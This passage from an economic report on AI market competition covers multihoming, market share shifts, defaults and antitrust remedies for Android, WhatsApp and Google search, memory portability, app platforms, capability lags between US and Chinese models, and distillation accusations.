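The bank's programmers might also use a coding assistant from Anthropic, and its lawyers a research tool built on Google's model. The manager would count both, but the Azure records would miss them. During the study, Azure's customers mostly used OpenAI's models, and Microsoft did not yet offer Anthropic's there. The Azure figures can also overstate multihoming, because a company that used two versions of an OpenAI model would count as multihoming even though it had only one supplier.

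The amount of work customers give a second-place company matters more than how many of them have tried its model. If half of all companies use a second model for 10% of their work, those second models together get only 5% of the total. To survive, a second-place company has to be the main supplier for some companies or some kinds of work, as Anthropic was for many programmers in 2025.

A backup is still valuable to the customer. Because the bank has tested another model, it knows roughly what switching would cost and can use that knowledge to negotiate. Light use of a second supplier may hold down the leader's prices while earning the second supplier very little.

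### The much larger number who don't pay

Card data cover only people who pay, so they miss most people who use AI. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of adult chatbot users in the United States at 115 million in 2026, up from 98 million a year earlier. A survey of roughly 15,000 consumers, reported in PYMNTS's *The Battle for AI Isn't About Models. It's About Habits* (2026), puts the number of people who use an AI model for at least one personal task higher, at 146 million, or 56% of consumers. If the card sample is typical of the country, only about one user in 15 or 20 pays.

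Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, while the median rose from $3.40 to only $11.40. A small number of enthusiasts evidently value chatbots very highly, but most users don't value them enough to justify a $20 subscription.

The question was about giving up all chatbots, so we can't learn much from the answers about loyalty to one. Somebody might want $100 to go without AI for a month, but only $2 to go without ChatGPT if they could use Gemini, Google's chatbot, instead. That would fit the card data, in which people are much more attached to AI than to any particular provider.

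In Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026* (2026), however, ChatGPT came first for name recall, association with particular tasks and likelihood of being chosen. Gemini was a strong second, but most consumers given a choice still picked ChatGPT. These answers reflect familiarity as much as quality. They may explain why so many first-time subscribers go to OpenAI, since people tend to pay for a product they already use.

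App store data give a better idea of what people do. According to a University of Maryland summary, *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* examines seven major AI assistants on iPhones and Android phones worldwide from May 2023 to December 2025. When a company launched an important product, the whole category tended to grow, and the leading assistants took few users directly from one another.

App store data is poorly suited to detecting a loss of loyalty, because a person can install Gemini without removing ChatGPT, then gradually stop opening ChatGPT. The launches may also have come when interest in AI was rising anyway. But the result agrees with the OpenRouter evidence that, up to the end of 2025, AI companies gained mostly from market growth and much less from taking each other's customers.

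### Is the leader losing share?

OpenAI has already lost first place among American businesses. The evidence comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software and can see which AI providers its customers pay. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that, of more than 85,000 businesses that use Ramp, 55.9% made at least one payment for AI in September 2026.

According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), the share of businesses paying OpenAI jumped in early 2023, kept rising through most of 2025 and then levelled off. The share paying Anthropic grew steadily from 2024 and much faster in early 2026. By October 2026, more of these businesses paid Anthropic than any other provider. Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had narrowed the gap during the summer, but not enough to regain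 the lead.

An early lead of several years did not lock these businesses in, but the figures don't show how many of them left OpenAI. OpenAI's line is flat, and a business that pays both companies counts once for each, so many may have added Anthropic without dropping OpenAI. Ramp's data also leave out free tools, AI features inside other software, and how much each company uses what it pays for. Google's share is especially hard to see in such data because many people use Gemini without paying for it separately.

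Among chatbot users generally, ChatGPT still leads, but by less than before. The estimate given earlier put its share at 59.5% in January 2025, and reports in June 2026 put it below half for the first time. Market trackers may count website visits, active app users or survey answers, so figures from different trackers may not measure the same thing. A website count would also miss people who use Gemini inside Google's other products.

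A market's leader can lose share without the market becoming less concentrated. Suppose three companies start with 60%, 15% and 10%, and fifteen small ones have 1% each. Later, the three have 45%, 27% and 18%, and only ten small companies remain. The leader has lost a quarter of its share, but the top three's combined share has risen from 85% to 90%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, however, falls from about 3,900 to 3,100, so by that measure the market has become more competitive. The change is good for the company in second place but probably bad for the small ones.

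It's unclear whether this is happening in AI. Anthropic's rise among businesses and Gemini's among consumers are consistent with it, and xAI remains much smaller than the two leaders in Ramp's data. But on OpenRouter, concentration stayed about the same during 2025, and developers outside the top ten kept several percent of the tokens. Ramp's shares overlap, so they can't be added together. Proof would require one tracker that counted every provider the same way over a couple of years, and a rise in the combined share among both consumers and businesses.

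Market growth may soon help followers less. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that businesses' spending on AI in Ramp's data rose 1.65% in October 2026, a new record, but only about 22% a year if it continues. The independent telephone companies lost ground when growth stopped, but their customers needed to reach one another. Because chatbot users don't, slower growth alone shouldn't tip the AI market toward one provider. But it would force providers to compete for customers who have already chosen a provider.

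### What a tipping market would look like

If the AI market were tipping, a few changes should appear together, and they should all favour the same company.

| What to measure | If the market is tipping | Evidence up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First-time customers | A growing proportion choose the leader | Most paying consumers are with OpenAI, but growth among businesses has favoured Anthropic |
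| Retention | Rises at the leader and falls elsewhere | Highest at OpenAI, though still only about 45% a year |
| Rivals' new models | Attract fewer of the leader's customers each time | Consumers still switch more when a strong model comes out |
| Multihoming | Falls as people drop every service except the leader's | Falling among consumers, and rising among companies on Azure up to June 2025 |
| Rank of the providers | The same company stays first and pulls away | Several changes on OpenRouter in 2025, and one among businesses in 2026 |

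Multihoming is the hardest of these to interpret because it can fall for different reasons. When a telephone market was tipping, people gave up their second telephone because nearly everyone they wanted to call had joined the larger network, so the service they cancelled was nearly always the smaller one. Consumers may be giving up their second AI subscription because either service now does everything they need. If people who subscribe to both ChatGPT and Claude are about equally likely to cancel either one, falling multihoming is a sign of close substitution. If nearly all of them keep ChatGPT, it is an early sign of tipping.

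Card records could settle this, since they show which subscriptions people cancel, which they keep, and which they choose when they start paying again after a break. Returning customers have tried at least one service and can pick any of them, so a follower that wins many of them is benefiting from more than the leader's neglect. If most go back to the company they left, low annual retention understates how many customers the leader keeps in the long run.

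## Do defaults, memory and app platforms tie users in?

An AI assistant can keep its users even when a rival's answers are just as good. It may come installed on their phones, store information about them that a new service would have to collect, or work with apps that the rival doesn't. Regulators have focused on assistants that come with a phone or a messaging app, partly because Google used defaults to protect its lead in search.

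### How a default works

A default is the service people get if they do nothing. In the earlier model of two services, being the default has the same effect as a lead in quality. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A comes with the phone, and having to find and install B lowers its value to users by 3 points. A then gets 65% of users without a network effect, and 87.5% with a network benefit of 6.

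The nuisance of switching may matter less than people's reluctance to try something else. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point. But when the economists paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep using it. After the economists changed some users' default to Bing, many of them never changed it back.

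Habit can also help a company without its own phone. Hundreds of millions of people sought out ChatGPT, and a company whose assistant comes with their next phone will have to persuade them to switch.

### Assistants built into Android

A built-in assistant can do things that an installed one can't. Suppose someone gets a text asking when their flight lands. Gemini can read the message on the screen, find the booking in an email and suggest a reply. A user with a rival app might have to open it, paste in the message, look up the flight and copy the answer back.

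*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026) describes how parts of Google's Android system favor Google's own assistant. Holding down the home button brings up Google's own tools, and a dedicated chip detects "Hey Google" but not a rival's name. Only one assistant at a time can search the data that apps store on the phone. Google also lets only Gemini use the channels through which an assistant can operate other apps.

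Scott Morton fears that these advantages could tip the market. Most people carry one phone, so a rival that can't work properly on it loses both the user and the chance to learn from them. Google could then improve Gemini with data that nobody else has. This claim about data is the weakest part of the argument for ordinary chat, where extra usage data seems to help only slightly. It is more plausible for agents that carry out tasks inside apps, since a provider can't easily learn how those tasks fail if the phone doesn't let its agent attempt them.

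The European Commission decided on 16 July 2026 that Google must open 11 Android features to rival assistants for free. About 60% of European mobile users have an Android device, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google has until 1 August 2027 to open most of the features. It has a further year to let several assistants listen for their own names at the same time, which would make multihoming much easier.

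The April draft had set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for many of these changes. The final version also lets Google require certification before a rival can use five of the more sensitive features, including those for operating other apps. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this gives Google back some of the discretion the draft had removed. Independent assessors will take part in certification, and each decision must come within four weeks, but Google will write the certification terms after consulting rivals and the Commission.

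A second decision on the same day requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines from January 2027, at a price set by a formula. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) confirms that chatbots with a search function qualify. Both decisions are binding, though Google can challenge them in court.

### What the American search case decided about AI

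In August 2024 a federal court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Google had paid Apple about 36% of search revenue for default placement on Apple's devices, and had required Android phone makers to install its search engine and put it on the home screen. The court concluded that these agreements kept rivals from getting the searches they needed to improve.

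In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta applied the remedies in the Google search case to AI products as well, although the trial had been about search. Google may not sign exclusive contracts for the Gemini app or require phone makers to take Gemini to get Google's app store. It must also share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. But Google did not have to sell its Chrome browser, and it can still pay to be the default in contracts of up to a year. Mehta was reluctant to go further partly because AI companies already looked like stronger challengers than most search engines had been.

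Annual contracts let rivals bid more often, but the leader can usually afford to outbid them. Suppose the leader earns 90 a year if it keeps the default and its rival fades away, while each earns 30 if they compete on equal terms. The leader would pay up to 60 to keep the default. The rival would pay at most 30 to prevent that, because that is all it would earn. The leader therefore wins the auction even if the two assistants are equally good, unless the phone maker thinks customers want the rival's.

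State enforcers have similarly argued to the appeals court that, without a ban on paying for defaults, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that judges in the search case and a separate advertising case found that Google broke the law but left its competitive tools in place. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.

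The case is still open. Government lawyers want the appeals court to uphold the verdict but stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that it competed on the merits. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They also disagree about how to carry out the existing order.

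### Apple's agreement with Google

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple would build its next generation of AI models on Gemini. The models would support a new version of Apple's assistant, Siri, which Apple presented that June. The companies did not publish the terms, but Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites earlier reports that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

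Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year under their search agreement, so Scott Morton warns against reading much into the reported $1 billion price for Gemini. Google could return that money by slightly raising its search payment. It would then in effect be paying for a place on the iPhone, even though Apple would appear to be buying a model from Google.

Even so, the agreement gives Google less than a search default does. An iPhone owner who searches in Apple's browser sees Google's page and its advertisements, but one who asks Siri a question deals with Apple. According to Google (2026), the new features will keep running on Apple's devices and Apple's own private cloud. Scott Morton adds that Apple will discard the personal data after answering. If so, Google gains revenue but few new Gemini users and probably little data. The default mainly protects Siri, since Apple can look for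 another supplier when the contract ends without iPhone owners changing anything.

Apple has left some room for other assistants. The new Siri app lets users switch to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reports that code in iOS 27 would let Claude work with Siri in the same way, though the code doesn't commit Apple to offering this. In June, Apple decided to delay the new Siri in the European Union, blaming the law that requires it to give rivals equal access.

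### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta owns WhatsApp and could use its network effect to favour its own assistant, Meta AI, by keeping other assistants out. On 15 October 2025, Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's interface for businesses to ban other companies' general-purpose chatbots. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026.

Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms while it investigated. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* reports the authority's concern that Meta had exclusive access to an enormous user base at an "unrepeatable" moment for training AI models.

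The European Commission opened its own case that month. Hancock reports in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* that Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee in March and offered them a free month in May. The Commission found that the fee kept rivals out as effectively as the ban had. On 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days. Ribera (2026) said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that without the order "the market could have tipped" before the investigation ended. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

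Meta said it would appeal. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* explains why withdrawing access is legally riskier for a dominant company than never granting it. If Meta had always kept rivals out, the Commission would generally have had to show that they could not do without WhatsApp. But the law firm also notes that a court suspended similar emergency measures within months in a 2001 case. When Steptoe published its analysis, the deadline for restoring access had passed without public confirmation that Meta had complied. The Commission has since published the full decision, which rejects Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

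Small rivals need WhatsApp more than large ones do. OpenAI said in late 2025 that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. Most of those 50 million could use ChatGPT's own app instead. A small company such as Luzia, a Spanish start-up that found its first users on WhatsApp, had far more to lose. The ban was therefore more likely to stop new challengers from growing than to dislodge ChatGPT.

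Bundling has worked less well in office software. In January 2026, Microsoft reported 15 million paid business seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and Outlook. The office software itself had more than 450 million, so only about 3% included the full assistant. Copilot cost extra, which gave companies a reason to compare it with other products. Microsoft has also added Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's, so even customers who choose Copilot are not tied to one developer's model.

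### What an assistant remembers

A chatbot can save short notes about a user, such as that they are vegetarian or write for lawyers, and add them to later conversations. It may also search old conversations. Businesses can upload documents, write standing instructions and build custom assistants for particular jobs. These features usually just add to the text the model reads before answering, without changing the model itself. This makes them easier to move to another service than a music service's taste profile, which consists of numbers that another company can't interpret.

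Consider a ten-person architecture practice that moves from one AI provider to another after two years.

| What the practice has built up | What happens when it moves |
|---|---|
| Drawings, contracts and other files | They transfer fully if the practice kept the originals in its own storage |
| Standing instructions and saved prompts | Staff can copy the text, but have to test it on the new model |
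| Past conversations | Staff can export and read them, but may not be able to continue them |
| The assistant's notes about each person | A written summary transfers, perhaps with gaps or mistakes |
| A custom assistant for planning applications | Its instructions and files transfer, but somebody has to rebuild it |
| Connections to email and accounts | The new provider may support them, but staff have to grant access again |
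| A model fine-tuned on the practice's reports | The training examples transfer, but the trained parameters usually don't |
| Knowing which answers need checking | Staff have to learn the new model's typical mistakes |

Suppose each employee needs six hours to get used to the new service, and rebuilding and testing take another 40 hours. At $50 an hour, the move costs $5,000. If subscriptions cost $30 per person a month, the practice pays $3,600 a year. A provider that charged 20% less would save it $720 a year, so the move would take almost seven years to pay for itself. But if the new assistant saved each person 15 minutes a week, that time would be worth about $6,000 a year, and the practice would recover the cost in ten months.

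Memory and customisation protect a provider well against a slightly cheaper rival but poorly against a clearly better one. The protection also depends on the customer, because a practice with 20 automated tasks has much more to rebuild than one whose staff only ask questions.

Providers have tried to make it easier for a rival's customers to switch. In March 2026, Anthropic promoted a tool for bringing memories into Claude. The user pastes a prepared request into the old chatbot asking it to list what it has stored about them, then pastes the answer into Claude. The old provider can't easily prevent this without stopping its chatbot from giving users that information. Google introduced a similar tool for Gemini the same month and also let users upload their old conversations. OpenAI lets people download their ChatGPT history. European privacy law gives people a right to the personal data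 they have supplied, but it is unclear whether that right covers what a company has inferred from the data.

It's harder to tell whether many people use these tools. Claude reached the top of Apple's American download chart around the time Anthropic promoted its import tool, but the company's public dispute with the Pentagon was also drawing attention to it. Downloads don't show how many new users imported anything, and neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published that number. Memory has not kept most paying consumers from leaving within a year, but ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past conversations only in April 2025, so memory's effect may still be growing.

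Comparing users with long and short histories would exaggerate how much a saved history ties users in, because people who like a service are more likely both to build up a long history and to stay. A provider could measure the effect better by offering an import tool to a random half of its new customers and comparing how many in each half remained after six months.

### Apps inside assistants

When outside companies build services for an assistant, an indirect network effect becomes possible, like the one that helped Windows and the iPhone.

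OpenAI's first attempt was a store for custom versions of ChatGPT, which opened in January 2024. Users had already made more than 3 million of them, but most were little more than instructions and a few files, which their makers could easily recreate elsewhere. In October 2025 OpenAI began letting companies put full apps inside ChatGPT. Someone looking for a flat could ask for Zillow's listings and see them on a map in the conversation. Other early partners included Spotify, Canva, Booking.com and Expedia.

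The cost of offering such apps on other assistants affects whether they favour the leader. Suppose assistant A has 800 million users and B has 80 million. A specialised app would earn $80,000 on A and $8,000 on B, and each version costs $20,000 to build. The developer will build it only for A. If a shared standard reduces the cost of the second version to $5,000, the developer will build both, and B will have the same app as A despite having a tenth of the users.

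The main standard of this kind is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. A company that wants assistants to use its service runs an MCP server, a program that lists the available actions and the information each one needs. For example, a calendar might offer "find a free hour" and "create a meeting". The assistant reads the list, picks an action and sends the details. The server carries out the action and returns the result.

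Without a standard, connecting five assistants to 200 services could take 1,000 separate connections. With a shared protocol, each assistant and service needs to support it only once, for a total of 205 implementations. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted one such protocol, MCP, during 2025, and OpenAI built its app system on it. That December, Anthropic handed MCP to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the main programming kits. Automated systems download these kits repeatedly, so the download figure is evidence of developer interest but doesn't measure how many people use the tools.

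MCP lets developers use the same connection to link an app to different assistants, but each assistant company still decides which apps to approve, which to suggest first and how they may charge. Users who switch assistants have to grant permissions again, and one model may misuse a tool that another handles well. Apple and Google similarly control access to their phones' app stores, even though developers can write much of an app once for both. If most customers find apps through ChatGPT's suggestions, OpenAI could gain power over developers even if no technical barrier stops them from offering their apps elsewhere.

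### Agents that shop

Shopping could produce an even stronger network effect, like the one that keeps buyers and sellers on Craigslist. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced a way to buy products without leaving ChatGPT, starting with sellers on Etsy. It also published the underlying protocol, developed with the payments company Stripe. Google announced a rival protocol in January 2026 with retailers including Walmart and Target. In March, OpenAI moved away from its original checkout and let shops handle more of the process.

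Shopping was still a small part of ChatGPT use in 2025, when OpenAI's researchers found that about 2% of messages concerned products to buy. With roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, that came to some 50 million, but this figure counts messages about products, not purchases made through ChatGPT.

Sellers also have little reason to choose only one assistant. A shop that already keeps a list of its products and prices can send it to several, much as hotels appear on more than one booking site. Sellers would be more tied to an assistant if it built up something they couldn't take with them, such as years of customer reviews or a record of reliable deliveries.

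Existing marketplaces can also try to keep AI assistants out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its browser agent from shopping on Amazon for users. An assistant that can't buy from the largest online shop is less useful, however many people have it. Amazon also has its own assistant to promote, so an old platform's network effect may determine which new platforms succeed. Meta tried to use WhatsApp in this way.

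### The closest parallel to earlier platforms

Defaults most resemble how Google defended its position in search, and they already affect which assistants people can easily use. App platforms come closest to the network effects that created earlier internet giants, because more users would attract more apps. So far, that effect has stayed weak because there are shared standards and sellers can use several assistants.

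The first sign of change would be important apps appearing only in the leading assistant, or reaching others months later. Developers' income would be more informative than the number of apps, since many apps in a store may go unused. If one assistant provided a large and growing share of that income, developers would put their best work there. Researchers could also study popular apps that launched on one assistant before another. If an app's regular customers moved to the first assistant and stayed after the app became available on the second, the app platform would be tying them in.

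Europe's Android decision allows a similar test of whether defaults tie users in. From August 2027, rival assistants should work much better on Android phones in the European Union, while Google need not change anything in countries without such a rule. If Gemini's share then falls in Europe compared with those countries, its privileged place on the phone was keeping users from switching. If its share changes by about the same amount in both, people were probably choosing Gemini for its answers, or the new access came too late to change their habits.

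## Do followers catch up with the leading models?

A clearly better model can win users over despite defaults and saved memories, so much depends on how long one developer can stay ahead. In the second half of 2026, the two strongest American developers were about level on general tests, and the best Chinese and open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind. A product that far behind is still useful to most customers. But if AI speeds up AI research, each month of delay will leave a follower with a larger gap in capability than it does now.

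### The size of the gap

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and keeps some of them private. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Z.ai, a Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, applied Epoch's method to Moonshot's Kimi K3 just after its release.

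| Comparison | Follower's model | Lag in months | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | April 2026 | CAISI |
| US and China, general ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 | June 2026 | CAISI |
| US and China, general ability | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 | July 2026 | scaling01 |
| Closed and open-weight, general ability | The best on each day | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
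| Closed and open-weight, visual reasoning | The best available | About 7 | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Closed and open-weight, hacking skills | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | October 2026 | Epoch AI |

The gap between Chinese and American models is largely the same as the gap between open-weight and closed models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the leading American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and never by less than four months.

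Leads among American developers are shorter. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 on Epoch AI's index, and the best widely available model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.6. According to Epoch, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so OpenAI was a little over two months ahead. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on the index. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch graded the models by hand on tasks from its own work. Claude averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, so models that tie on the index can still differ greatly on a particular job.

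### How to count a lag in months

To calculate a lag, Epoch takes the follower's best score on a given day and finds the last day when the leading model scored no higher. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. American models had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on its first day. After that, China's lag grew by a day every day until a Chinese developer released a higher-scoring model, so the average lag over a year is longer than the lag on release days.

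Another method converts the difference in scores into time. The best American model on 20 April, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, 6.1 points more than Kimi K2.6. At 14 points a year, that difference equals 5.3 months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the same calculation gave 6.6 months, although Kimi K2.6 had not changed.

The estimated lag also depends on how catching up is defined. For its four-month estimate for open-weight models, Epoch counts a follower as level with an older model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. If the follower's estimated score had to be higher, the lag would be six months. Epoch also measured an average gap of 8 points over the same period, which is nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

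All of these methods compare the follower with the leader's past, but a government planning ahead may care more about when the follower will reach the leader's present level. By scaling01's estimate, the best American model in July was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in a restricted programme on 7 April. On current trends, Moonshot would reach that level in late December, 8.6 months after the launch, and Z.ai would reach it 8.8 months after the launch. These forecasts depend on a handful of models, and their 90% ranges together run from about 7 to 12 months. Still, they show that a follower can be five months behind by one definition and nearly nine by another.

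Percentages are harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap between American and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put it at around 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). On Epoch's scale, Kimi K2.6 scored 3.9% below GPT-5.4 Pro, a gap that represented five months of progress. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. If Epoch had subtracted 100 points from every score, the same gap would have been 10.6%.

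### Why tests can understate the lag

A follower can look almost level with the leading models on one test and far behind on another. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two American models, published in July 2026, are an example.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
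| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Turning software flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

All three models get nearly full marks in maths, so we can't use those scores to tell them apart. PortBench is harder, and CAISI has not made its tasks public. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch thinks the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 tests, found open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

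Kimi K3 showed a similar contrast in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest public models at building web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena. A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The best American models also took full control of the target software in about 20 of 41 other tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

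But government tests can overstate the gap for ordinary customers. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, while the public versions refuse certain requests. CAISI is also part of a government that is competing with China, though it seems to have treated GLM-5.2 fairly. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the maths tests, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

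The most important omission is models that developers have not released. From 24 February 2026, some Anthropic employees had a version of Mythos Preview, but the public had no model of about that level until Fable 5 came out in June. Anyone comparing public models during those 15 weeks would have underestimated Anthropic. In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese developers may hold models back too, but a follower trying to win customers has more reason to release its best work quickly.

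### How followers catch up

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A follower has several ways to make up for having less computing power, but each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

The most obvious shortcut for followers is to use published ideas. After OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, several other developers built similar models within months, some with several times less computing power. Rivals can learn even from a vague announcement that an approach works, which saves them from exploring some dead ends. They still have to train a model, which might take three months. The leader keeps working during that time, and can also read the followers' papers.

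Researchers take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs. This probably helps the leaders at least as much as the followers, since the leaders can pay more. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Korinek and Vipra add that researchers prefer to work where computing power is plentiful.

Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed for any given level of capability. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model of December 2025 with a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used for the original GPT-4, and V3.2 scored about 20 points higher. Epoch also found that a model small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip typically matches the frontier within a year. Followers can therefore afford to match what was recently the frontier, but the leader can apply the same methods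 with a larger budget.

Open weights let followers share the work of catching up. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that open release has kept Chinese developers near the frontier despite their shortage of computing power. By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, by aiproem, cites some people in the industry who say that DeepSeek supplies a strong base model and other Chinese companies close the remaining gap through post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and complete tasks. If so, many companies avoid the most expensive step, training the base model, but they would all suffer if DeepSeek fell behind or stopped publishing.

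### Distillation and the American accusations

Distillation favours followers more than the other shortcuts do, because the leader has no stronger model to copy. A follower sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. Epoch reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

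How close a follower gets to the leading model depends on which ability it is trying to copy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a smaller Qwen model, the copy solved 94.3% of the problems in a maths test, compared with R1's 97.3%. On difficult science questions, the copy scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%. A much smaller copy scored only 33.8% on the science questions.

Epoch's rough guess is that distillation has the same effect as giving a follower several times as much computing power, but not ten times. If the leaders quadruple the computing power behind their models every year, close to the growth Korinek and Vipra report, a follower with a tenth as much and equally good methods would be 20 months behind. If distillation effectively tripled its computing power, it would be about 10 months behind. Measured lags are shorter than that, so other shortcuts probably help too, or the difference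 in computing power for training is smaller than the difference in total spending.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that since late 2024 the companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies say the companies got around geographic restrictions by using resellers known as "transfer stations", and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they call these campaigns the core of the companies' AI strategy.

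China dismissed the accusations (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). People who agree that distillation happens also disagree about how much it has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it part of the reason, according to Just Security. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

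The agencies' strongest claim is probably overstated. Billions of tokens can teach a model how to reason through a problem or use a tool, but base models learn from trillions. To develop strong reasoning, a company also has to run its own reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. Distillation may explain how quickly Chinese models pick up a new skill once an American model has it, but much less about the rest of their ability.

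The White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that distilled models may not keep their abilities once American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Leading companies can also stop distillation by not selling their best models, but then they give up the revenue from them. Distillation can bring a follower close to the best model on sale, but not past it.

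### When AI speeds up AI research

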